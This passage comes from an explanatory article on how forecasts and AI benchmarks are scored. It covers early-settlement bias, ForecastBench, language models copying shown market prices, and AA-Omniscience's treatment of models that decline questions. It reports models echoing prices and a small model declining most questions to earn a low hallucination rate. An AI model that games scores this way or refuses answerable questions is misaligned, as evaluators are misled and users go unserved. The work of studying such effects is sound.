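Lehmann gives two remedies for the bias in settled questions. One is to exclude every question whose deadline has not passed, even if its answer is already known. Paleka and colleagues recommend the same rule for backtests, including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the evaluation date. The rule is simple, but it discards data, and in the example with a single deadline it leaves nothing to score until the year is over.

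Lehmann's preferred remedy is to collect probabilities by date. A forecaster might give an event a 3.5% chance of happening by early February, 18% by the end of June and 35% by the end of the year. Whenever the evaluation takes place, the evaluator can compare the forecast for that date with whether the event has happened by then, even if it could still happen later.

When a forecast gives only the probability for a full period, anyone evaluating it early has to guess the probability for the part that has passed. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in parts of California over the following 30 years. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area given less than a 10% chance of a quake above 6.7. Judging the forecasts only by the earthquakes that have happened makes them seem too low, and the full period does not end until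 2038. Lehmann suggests that an evaluator could assume the risk is the same every year. A 10% chance over 30 years then becomes about 4% by 2019, but the evaluation tests that assumption as well as the forecasts.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, by Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, uses a simulation to show how this affects a ranking of forecasters. The simulation has 10,000 products, each of which eventually fails. The time to failure is the sum of three random parts that average three months, two months and one month. Three forecasters know the first two parts for each product and estimate only the last. One correctly expects it to average one month, one expects half a month and so predicts failures too early, and one expects three months and so predicts them too late. Another forecaster knows only the first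 part but has the correct averages for the other two.

The score, called the continuous ranked probability score, amounts to the sum of the Brier scores for the question "will it have failed by this date?" at every date. A lower score is again better.

| What the evaluator scores | Well informed, correct | Well informed, too early | Well informed, too late | Less informed, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
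| Only products that failed within 4 months | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 | 0.841 |
| All products, dates up to 6 months | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 | 0.440 |
| All products, dates up to 12 months | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 | 0.920 |
| All products, all dates | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 | 0.949 |

After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. If only those are scored, the forecaster who predicts failures too early ranks first, ahead of one who uses the same information correctly. Scoring every product on the dates up to a cut-off ranks the two in the right order, even at six months.

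Taggart and colleagues also tried a score that other researchers had designed for data in which some events have not happened yet. For products still working at the cut-off, the score uses the forecast only up to that date. For products that have failed, it uses the whole forecast, including the months after the cut-off. With a cut-off at two months, this score again ranked the early-biased forecaster first.

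The table also contains a reversal that better scoring does not remove. The well-informed forecaster that errs toward caution, predicting failures too late, beats the less informed one at six months but loses to it at twelve. It knows two of the three parts, so it can tell which products cannot fail yet, and in the first months that knowledge outweighs its bias. Later, as more products reach the point where they could fail, the bias hurts its accuracy more. The six-month ranking is correct for anyone who needs forecasts only for that period, but it is misleading as a measure of how well the two forecasters predict the whole year.

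### Scores that reward early alarm

So far, the forecasters have reported what they believed, regardless of how the evaluator scored them. People who know how a platform calculates its scores may adjust their forecasts to score better, and early settlement gives them a reason to.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines a scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open and other forecasting sites that ran on the same software. Forecasters could update daily, and the sites averaged their daily Brier scores over the time the question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed and the average covered only the days until then.

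Their proof uses a question that is open for a year. There is a 10% chance that the event happens after two weeks, and otherwise it doesn't happen at all. If it does happen, those two weeks make up the forecaster's entire score. If it doesn't, they are only 2 of 52 weeks. A forecaster who says p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The expected score is lowest when p is about 74%. Someone who honestly says 10% can expect a score of 0.081, while someone who says 74% can expect 0.026, less than a third of that. In a milder example, where the event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the period and no chance after that, the best answer is 75%.

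The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter relative to the whole. For a 1% chance on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen put the best answer at 99.86%. That figure seems to be a mistake, since the calculation they use for the 10% case gives about 88% here. Their conclusion still holds, because the best answer approaches 100% as the early period shrinks.

They also give an example of forecasts that look inflated. On Good Judgment Open, the crowd's initial estimate of the chance that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 was, in their view, much too high, and it later fell. They doubt that people inflated their forecasts deliberately, and suggest that forecasters may simply learn from what the score rewards. One question isn't enough to tell whether this happened or the crowd just misjudged the odds. The proof shows that the incentive exists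 and how large it can be, but not how many forecasters respond to it.

The solution is to set each day's weight in advance. If the event happens two weeks into a 52-week question, those two weeks should still count for only 2/52 of the score. The forecaster's best answer is then 10% again. Metaculus uses this method. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that the days between an early settlement and the planned closing date count as zero because people could otherwise game a question about a Moon landing before 2030 by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. However, people who were right about an early event get surprisingly few points under this rule. Many would prefer to move the closing date back to just before the event, but Metaculus does not allow this if the timing affects the outcome.

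Even a proper score can reward early alarm if forecasters are impatient. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. She could win the match in the second game but could lose it only in the third. A forecaster who is rewarded as soon as the match is decided, and who values earlier rewards more, has reason to give extra weight to a quick win for Alice. If each game is even, her true chance of winning the match is 75%, but a forecaster who values a reward 20% more when it comes one game sooner does best to report about 77%.

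Hoga and Lehmann looked for this in practice by comparing Metaculus questions that settle on a scheduled date, such as elections, with questions about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. They used only questions whose deadlines had passed. Events forecast at 25% happened 23.2% of the time for scheduled questions and 17.1% of the time for unscheduled ones. The difference remained when they compared each of 202 forecasters' results on the two types of question and balanced the topics. Using their model, they estimate an average forecast of 79% for unscheduled events that happened 70% of the time.

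Impatience is probably not the whole explanation. To move an honest 70% up to 79%, a forecaster would have to value points on the day of the event about 60% more than points at the deadline, yet the median forecast horizon was only 118 days. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a cognitive bias could produce the same pattern. They think this is unlikely because forecasts were too low on a small set of questions with reversed wording, where only "no" could come early. But people who overestimate the chance of change would make both errors.

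Whatever the cause, these forecasts were too high. Including questions that settle before their deadlines makes forecasts look too low, so an evaluator who leaves such questions in the data could conclude that the forecasters were well calibrated when they were overestimating the probabilities.

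## Live forecasting contests between AI systems, people and simple rules

In a live contest, everyone forecasts events that have not happened yet, so no entrant can have seen the answers. The organisers still have to decide how long to wait before ranking the entrants. ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, publishes one ranking after about ten days and another after fifty. It compares language models with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

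### How ForecastBench works

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) describes a contest in which entrants receive 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which software writes from templates and public data series. One asks whether the Philippines will have more riots in the 30 days before a given date than in an average 30-day period in the preceding year. The other half are *market questions*, taken from four sites where people bet on or forecast public events. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

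Entrants can forecast the same dataset question for up to eight dates. ForecastBench (2025), a presentation by the project's team, lists horizons from 7 to 3,650 days. Each date has its own forecast and score, much as Lehmann recommends. The bias from scoring only settled questions is therefore mainly a risk for the market half, where the Mars question can settle early only as a "yes".

Entrants who join at different times answer different questions, and the Brier score of someone who got easy ones would overstate their skill. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question on the main board, the estimate is the Brier score of the market's own price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the price scores 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01, which becomes −0.03 after the adjustment. For dataset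 questions, a statistical model estimates question difficulty and forecaster accuracy together, using the overlap in who answered what. The final score gives market and dataset questions equal weight.

ForecastBench entrants have little room to skip questions. They must cover 95% of them to appear on the leaderboard, and ForecastBench fills in any missing forecast as 50%.

### Ten days, fifty days and later

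ForecastBench adds a new model to its main leaderboard 50 days after the model enters, because Bastani and colleagues found that reliable performance estimates took about that long. A preliminary leaderboard ranks the model once at least 225 of its dataset questions have settled, which typically takes ten days. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that its stability analysis suggests these early results are robust.

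*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the contest's data, reports that the agreement between rankings on market questions levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order. After 50 days, about 70% of the models in the top quarter are still there, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

The agreement between the rankings counts against a strong timing effect, because they would not agree so well if cautious systems generally led early and fell behind later. The result also fits the theory, because ForecastBench uses short questions and scores each at its own deadline, which is noisy but does not favour caution.

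However, the evidence covers only the horizons tested so far. After ten days, only dataset forecasts with horizons of ten days or less can have settled, and after fifty days, only those with horizons of fifty days or less. ForecastBench's first human comparison dates from July 2024, so its longest forecasts will not settle until 2034. An early ranking may be a good guide to performance over the next few months but provide little evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

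Some early results have also changed quickly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. By mid-April only one was, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), which dismisses the earlier result as noise in a small sample. That is probably right, but the overall ranking may still have been stable, since a small change in scores could have put three models below the superforecasters. These results don't show whether those three were more cautious or bolder than the one that stayed above.

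### Copying the market price

A forecaster can avoid making its own judgment by copying the market's forecast. This is a form of caution, but it works much better than hedging at the base rate. The copied forecasts differ between questions and are usually well calibrated, so they score well on resolution too. Murphy's decomposition cannot distinguish a copier from a skilled forecaster, because the copied forecasts are as skilful as the market's.

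ForecastBench makes it easy to copy the market, since the prompts for its main leaderboard include a recent market price. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best language model on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices it was shown. The model gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation was half a percentage point.

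Dominus later compared every sufficiently active entrant with the market, using 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. With so many tests, a few entrants would appear to beat the market by luck. After a correction for this, no entrant demonstrably beat it.

Dominus describes this as losing to the price the entrants "were shown", but ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer one was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. A model that copied the price in its prompt would therefore do worse than the benchmark, and could be among the 442. Dominus gives a fairer comparison elsewhere in the analysis, where 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) would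 have done at least as well by copying the older price.

The institute's own models provide a cleaner experiment, because they answered the same questions with and without the price. They were scored on the Brier Index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts worse overall.

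Many of the questions leave little room to improve on the market, since half had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If an event has a 3% chance and the market price is 3%, the market's expected Brier score is 0.029, so perfect foresight could gain only 0.029 on average. A forecaster who says 20% instead does 0.029 worse than the market on average. At a price of 50%, perfect foresight would gain 0.25. In a contest full of nearly decided questions, independent mistakes can therefore lose a lot compared with what independent skill can gain.

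The evaluation date might add to the copier's advantage. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduces the live contest Prophet Arena, groups forecasts by how long before settlement the models made them. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but the market was the most accurate in the last hours because traders reacted to news faster. An early snapshot contains only short-horizon forecasts, where copying works best. Dominus did not divide the ForecastBench results by horizon, so they cannot show whether the copier's advantage shrinks with time.

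Copying the crowd's forecast can look even better before a question settles. Paleka and colleagues point out that ForecastBench, as they described it in 2025, judged forecasts on open questions against the crowd's forecast. A system could match that forecast perfectly by looking it up, whatever happened later. Dominus avoided this problem by using only settled questions.

### Have the models caught up with superforecasters?

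In July 2026, the institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Seventeen submissions were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary board.

A test of the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the human forecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values do not establish a difference in accuracy, but they also do not show that there is none. The human results cover only 57 settled market questions and 521 settled dataset questions. The institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority, and that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

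Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and had little chance to update, although earlier experiments found that teams do better. In its April article, Good Judgment added that developers now know the dataset templates and can train for them, and that most of the settled questions are short-range.

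These are reasonable objections, and the institute had already conceded some of them. The company also suspects that the leading systems simply copy market prices. Copying cannot fully explain Cassi's results, because its Brier Index on market questions is 5.7 points above what the price in the prompt would have scored and more than four points above what the newer price would have scored. The superforecasters also saw the market price, and some referred to it in their explanations.

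Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, as evidence of superforecasters' judgment. It highlights September 2025, when the superforecasters were 100% sure of a rate cut and the market was in the low 90s. The cut came, but a single correct forecast at 100% is very weak evidence of skill. On one decision, forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by just 0.0064, and the superforecasters would have received the worst possible score if there had been no cut.

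Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the two biggest problems in the comparison. Its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, and the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that a team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points a question below a team of ten professionals, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, the gap had been about 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a latest gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from zero. These results make rough parity on short-term questions more plausible than ForecastBench alone does. They do not cover long-term questions, since the spring questions all settled within about five months.

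The date also affects how ForecastBench displays its scores. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the scale's reference point, the market's average Brier score, which had risen by 36.9% as other questions settled. The superforecasters' lead over the market remained 0.0173. The shift affects everyone on the leaderboard and doesn't change their order, but a reader who compared the two published figures would think the superforecasters had become less accurate.

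### The forecasts from 2022

The questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered much longer periods. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends, some reaching to the end of the century. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of them.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the existing trend. The groups' median forecasts did better than individual participants and may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

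The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which had not happened, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting little change also worked for green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median expert had expected $3.50, and the median superforecaster, who was more cautious, had expected $4.50.

The more cautious forecasters did worse on the tournament's AI questions, which covered three benchmarks and when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. An evaluator who scored that question in June 2025, counting "not yet" as "no", would have ranked the superforecasters ahead, but scoring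 it after the July result would have put the experts ahead.

A few more outcomes of this kind could change the overall ranking. The next large group of questions settles in 2030, and one of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If the answer is "no", the 1% forecast will have the better Brier score by 0.008. If it is "yes", the 9% forecast will be better by 0.152, enough to offset nineteen such questions that settle as "no".

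| Brier score | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| Forecast of 9% | 0.0081 | 0.8281 |

The lower forecast is the better policy if such events happen less than 5% of the time. An early evaluation with no events in it can't show whether the true rate is 1% or 9%, but the 1% forecaster will rank first. The same evaluators could compare the same people with the no-change and trend rules again by 2030. So far there is only one evaluation date, and the new questions will differ from the first 38, so that comparison won't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of a change of subject.

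The early scores have not helped identify whose long-range forecasts to trust either. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100.

### How bold bets win contests

The no-change rule does well on average when little happens, but finishing first in a large field is different because the winner only needs to be right once.

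MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how much luck still affects forecasters' rankings after a given number of questions. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 50% while another is always off by ten percentage points. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by 0.01, but that forecaster will still be ahead by luck about 16% of the time after 100 questions and about 2% of the time after 400.

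Those odds are for a single rival. If twenty such forecasters enter, each making its own random errors, at least one will beat the perfect forecaster about 97% of the time after 100 questions, and roughly a third of the time after 400. A contest with many entrants therefore needs far more questions to find the best forecaster than a comparison between two forecasters does.

People who care about winning can also take risks on purpose. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, describes the incentives in his department's football forecasting contests. Players who are just behind near the end have reason to exaggerate their forecasts, because honest ones are unlikely to put them in first place, while the leader has reason to be cautious. When MacKay was ahead in 2010, he made his last forecasts more cautious than his own calculations and found that they nearly matched the bookmakers'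 odds, which his closest rival had been submitting all along. MacKay won by 0.002, and he would now require a margin ten times as large before ruling out luck.

Paleka and colleagues describe a bolder strategy of betting on one event that affects many answers. Before the 2024 US election, a forecaster answering questions about 2025 policy could have assumed that one candidate would win and adjusted every forecast to match. If the guess was right, nearly all the forecasts would improve.

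Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A hidden fair toss determines whether all the coins in a contest land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster, who cannot see the hidden toss, says 50% for each coin. One gambler says 67% for each coin and another says 33%. The paper uses a logarithmic score, but the Brier score gives the same order. The expected Brier score is 0.222 for the gambler who guessed right, 0.250 for the honest forecaster and 0.333 for the other gambler. Over many contests, each gambler averages 0.278, which is worse than the honest forecaster's 0.250, but in any one contest a gambler will probably win.

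More coins make this worse. With 20 coins, the honest forecaster wins about 18% of the time, when the flips happen to come out nearly even. With 100 coins, it wins only about 4% of the time. Extra questions reduce the luck in the individual flips but not the luck in the hidden toss they all share.

It is unclear how often AI systems win this way. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models are consistent enough to carry one assumption through hundreds of answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of this research, reports contrary evidence from a survey of bot makers in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest. Among the winners, limiting how extreme a forecast could be was the practice most strongly associated with better results, with a correlation of 0.48. That does not prove the limits helped, since the makers who used them may have been more careful in other ways. Metaculus's logarithmic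 scoring also penalizes a confident mistake much more than the Brier score does.

### Beating the average and finishing first

A single contest can make both extreme caution and extreme boldness look like skill. A contest might ask 100 questions, ten on each of ten possible upheavals. Each upheaval has an independent 10% chance of happening, and if it does, all ten of its questions end in "yes". Nobody can tell which upheavals are more likely.

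One entrant forecasts 0% on every question, and another forecasts 10%, its honest estimate. Ten gamblers each pick a different upheaval and forecast 90% on the questions about it and 10% on the rest.

| Brier score | No upheaval (35% of contests) | One upheaval (39%) | Two upheavals (19%) | Average over all contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Always says 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.170 | 0.090 |
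| Average gambler | 0.090 | 0.154 | 0.218 | 0.154 |
| Best gambler, identified afterwards | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.066 |

The entrant that always says 0% beats the average gambler in the 93% of contests that have fewer than three upheavals, so someone who compares it with the typical entrant will conclude that it is a good forecaster. But a gambler finishes first in the 65% of contests that have at least one upheaval. Someone who looks only at the winner will conclude that bold forecasting works. The honest forecaster never finishes first, although it has the best average score of any strategy an entrant could choose in advance. If the organisers hire the winning gambler, its expected score in the next contest is 0.154.

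Metaculus ranks bots by total score instead of average score, which makes it harder to win by getting lucky on a few questions. In spring 2026, a bot that answered only 51 of 297 questions finished 41st, although its average would have put it in the top five. Ranking by total rewards good forecasters for answering more questions. But Metaculus scores each forecast relative to those of other entrants, so a bot can still protect its total by skipping questions on which it would probably do worse than they do.

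Even without gambling, the order at the top of a leaderboard may not reflect real differences in skill. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) examined GIFT-Eval, a ranking of systems that predict numerical series such as sales or traffic. After correcting for multiple tests, it found no statistically significant difference between neighbouring entries in the top ten. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a live contest for similar systems, the lead alternated among four models across four weekly snapshots. New data may have favoured different models each week, but we would also expect the lead to change if the models were nearly equal.

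Paleka and colleagues propose testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecasting date for each, so that one election or financial crisis cannot decide every result. A 50-day wait only partly achieves this. A ForecastBench entrant can take part in four rounds in that time, but all four fall within the same two months and may depend on the same events.

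## One-off tests in which a model may decline

Unlike ForecastBench, many tests let a language model decline to answer, so their designers have to decide how to score a non-answer. Evaluators can mark a factual quiz the same day, so late outcomes can't explain why a cautious model does well in one quiz and badly in another. The difference comes from the scoring rule, the questions or the competitors.

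### Three scores from one set of answers

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a factual test called AA-Omniscience. It began with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, each with a short, exact answer (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The models cannot search the web and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

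Artificial Analysis calculates three scores from these marks. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The *hallucination rate* looks only at the questions it did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. The *Omniscience Index* adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one and ignores the rest, on a scale from −100 to 100. If A is the accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then

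index = 100 × [A − H(1 − A)]

A hypothetical model answers 10% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 1% of the rest. Its wrong answers make up 0.9% of all questions, so its index is 9.1. A second model answers 60% correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, which gives it 20% wrong answers and an index of 40. The first model has a far better hallucination rate, 1% against 50%, although it answers only a sixth as many questions correctly. The 50% is also easy to misread as the share of the second model's answers that are wrong, which is only 25%. The hallucination rate is higher because it leaves out the questions the model got right.

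A real model comes close to the first one. In autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B* (2026) puts the model's index at −1 and explains that it declined the vast majority of the questions. By the formula above, these two rounded figures put its accuracy between 0 and 1%, or fewer than 60 correct answers out of 6,000.

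Artificial Analysis presented the result as a success because other models of that size guessed freely and scored between −70 and −89. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked whether MiniCPM5-1B was almost the ideal tool for retrieving knowledge, since it had beaten the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenBMB replied that it was not, explaining that the questions were beyond a model of this size and that "high non-hallucination can sometimes reward conservative behavior".

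MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model in the same family, is a less extreme case. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% of all questions right and scored −12. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B got twice as many right but scored −53 because it guessed far more often. Both models would have scored higher on the index by answering nothing.

### A score of zero in 2025 and in 2026

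A model that declines every question has an index of zero. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues point this out themselves and add that no real model came close to declining everything. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

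Shortly afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models scored above zero, led by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 13. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 40 by June 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of the benchmark, lists scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise since 2025 is probably larger than these figures show.

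A model that always declines was about five points behind the leader at launch and is now 54 points behind. The gap depends on the date because declining always scores zero while other models have improved. Unlike in the clinic, no late outcomes are involved. Among the smallest models, scores had not improved enough by May 2026 to make declining a losing strategy.

The current leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, also ranks first partly because it declines to answer some questions. Its hallucination rate is 11%, which with an index of 54 implies an accuracy of about 59%. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but by the same arithmetic its hallucination rate is roughly 70%. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but gives far fewer wrong answers. If the index deducted less than about half a point for each wrong answer, instead of a full point, Fable 5.1 would rank ahead of Carbon.

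### When declining is the right choice

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs L points and declining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering. That is more than zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

| Cost of a wrong answer, compared with the value of a right one | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
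| Nothing | 0% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| The same | 50% |
| Three times as much | 75% |
| Nine times as much | 90% |

AA-Omniscience uses the middle row, but its instructions to the models omit this. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure follows the instructions but loses points for it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold to 33%.

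A model needs good calibration to follow the rule. If it is right only 40% of the time when it estimates an 80% chance of being right, it will answer questions that it should decline. The rule also assumes that declining carries no penalty, which is true in a quiz but often false elsewhere. If declining loses D points, the threshold falls to (L − D)/(1 + L). With L at 3 and D at 1, it drops from 75% to 50%. In the clinic, D is the harm from a missed illness. The one-month score in effect sets D to zero, so it rewards a system for declining more often than it should.

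The top row of the table describes most tests of language models. They count correct answers and give a wrong answer the same zero as a blank, so a model should guess even when it is unlikely to be right. Jackson and colleagues report that Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that models keep inventing facts because developers train them to do well on tests that reward guessing. In the launch results, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and Claude 4.5 Haiku 16%, but GPT-5 guessed wrongly on 81% of what it did not know and Haiku on 26%. Because the index penalises wrong answers, Haiku scores higher on it, at about −6 compared with about −10 for GPT-5. A test that counted only correct answers would put GPT-5 far ahead.

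A model that often guesses can still rank first when wrong answers are penalized. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in 2025 despite a hallucination rate of 88%, because it knew so much more than its rivals that its correct answers outweighed the penalties. A low penalty is also sometimes right. According to the launch article for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), an attempt that might fail can still be useful when a model is writing new code. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, but someone who asks about a tax rule may never notice that the answer was made up.

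Artificial Analysis has since added a small reward for declining to answer to its overall ranking. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the overall score, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that declined every question would get the full 5%, as much as a model would earn from accuracy by answering half of the questions correctly.

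### Errors at each level of coverage

None of the three scores measures whether a model declines the right questions. An evaluator can test this by varying how sure the model must be before it answers, and measuring what share of its answers are wrong as it answers more or fewer questions.

A hypothetical model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it had to answer them all. It is very sure of 400 answers, and 380 of those are right. It is moderately sure of another 300, and 180 of those are right. It is mostly guessing on the last 300, and 40 of those are right.

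| Coverage | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | The same, if the model declines at random | Points per 100 questions, wrong answers costing 1 | Points per 100 questions, wrong answers costing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 40% | 36 | 32 |
| 70% | 20% | 40% | 42 | 14 |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 20 | −60 |

The second column, plotted against the first, is the model's *error-against-coverage curve*. If a model can distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, its error rate is low at low coverage and rises as it answers harder questions. If it declines at random, the curve is flat, because it discards right and wrong answers in equal proportion. The last two columns show where on the curve the model should stop. It should answer questions in the moderately sure group, where it is right 60% of the time, if the penalty is one point but not if it is three.

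A leaderboard result is a single point on such a curve, so comparisons are hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose by four points. If the predecessor had cut its wrong answers that much by declining at random, it would also have lost nearly half its right answers, so Astra's improvement isn't just a result of declining more often. But Astra is also a more capable model, and these two results don't show how much of the improvement came from better judgment about when to answer and how much from greater knowledge.

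### The Refusal Index

In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) plot a version of this curve, with the share of all questions that a model answers correctly against the share that it declines. They summarize the curve's shape in one number, the *Refusal Index*, where "refusal" means abstention. The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A value of 1 means that the harder a question is for the model, the more likely the model is to decline it, and a value of 0 means that difficulty and declining are unrelated.

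One run of a test reveals neither of these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues run it twice. In the first run, the model may decline to answer. In the second, they ask it the declined questions again and tell it to answer. They can then count how many of the declined questions it would have got wrong and how many right. The method assumes that these counts depend on two quantities with bell-shaped distributions, the model's reluctance to answer and the difficulty of the question, and finds the correlation between them that best fits the counts.

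For example, a model might decline 500 of 1,000 questions and get half of the 1,000 wrong when it has to answer them all. If it declined at random, the declined questions would include about 250 that it gets wrong, and the index would be 0. If they included 350, the index would be about 0.57. MiniCPM5-1B's hallucination rate could not distinguish these cases. A second pass would show whether the model had declined any questions it could have answered.

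Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, using four sets of instructions, from bold to cautious, to vary how often a model declined. They report the effect in detail for five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The gap in refusal rate between the boldest and most cautious instructions averaged 98% of a model's usual rate. The share of correct answers among those given rose by 49%, so a user would have found the cautious version more reliable. The Refusal Index changed by only 7% on average, but this understates the change because increases in some models partly cancelled decreases in others. Ignoring direction, the typical change was about 18%, and for Google's Gemma-3-12B it was 42%. Even so, the instructions changed how often the models declined much more than how well they chose what to decline, which means that telling a model to be careful mostly moves it along its existing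 curve.

Accuracy explains only about a quarter of the differences in the Refusal Index between models. The Claude models and most of the Qwen models scored higher on the index than their accuracy would predict, while the Gemini and GPT-4.1 models scored lower. Across five models, the average index on questions drawn from Wikipedia was 0.48 when researchers gave the models no accompanying passage, 0.32 when they gave a passage that left the answer out, and 0.24 when the passage contained conflicting answers.

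The Refusal Index is less dependable for ranking models than for checking whether a change in instructions has improved one of them. Pan and colleagues compared rankings across eight test settings, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random ones 0.25. The Refusal Index scored 0.47, compared with 0.87 for plain accuracy. They argue that accuracy-based rankings agree mostly because of how much the models know. When they remove the influence of accuracy and refusal rate, the Refusal Index scores 0.49 and the other measures score 0.39 or less. That is a fair defence of what the index measures, but 0.49 is still only moderate agreement. A high Refusal Index also doesn't show whether a model declines too often, since the model could put all the questions in the right order and still answer only the easiest ten.

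### Refusals that earn points

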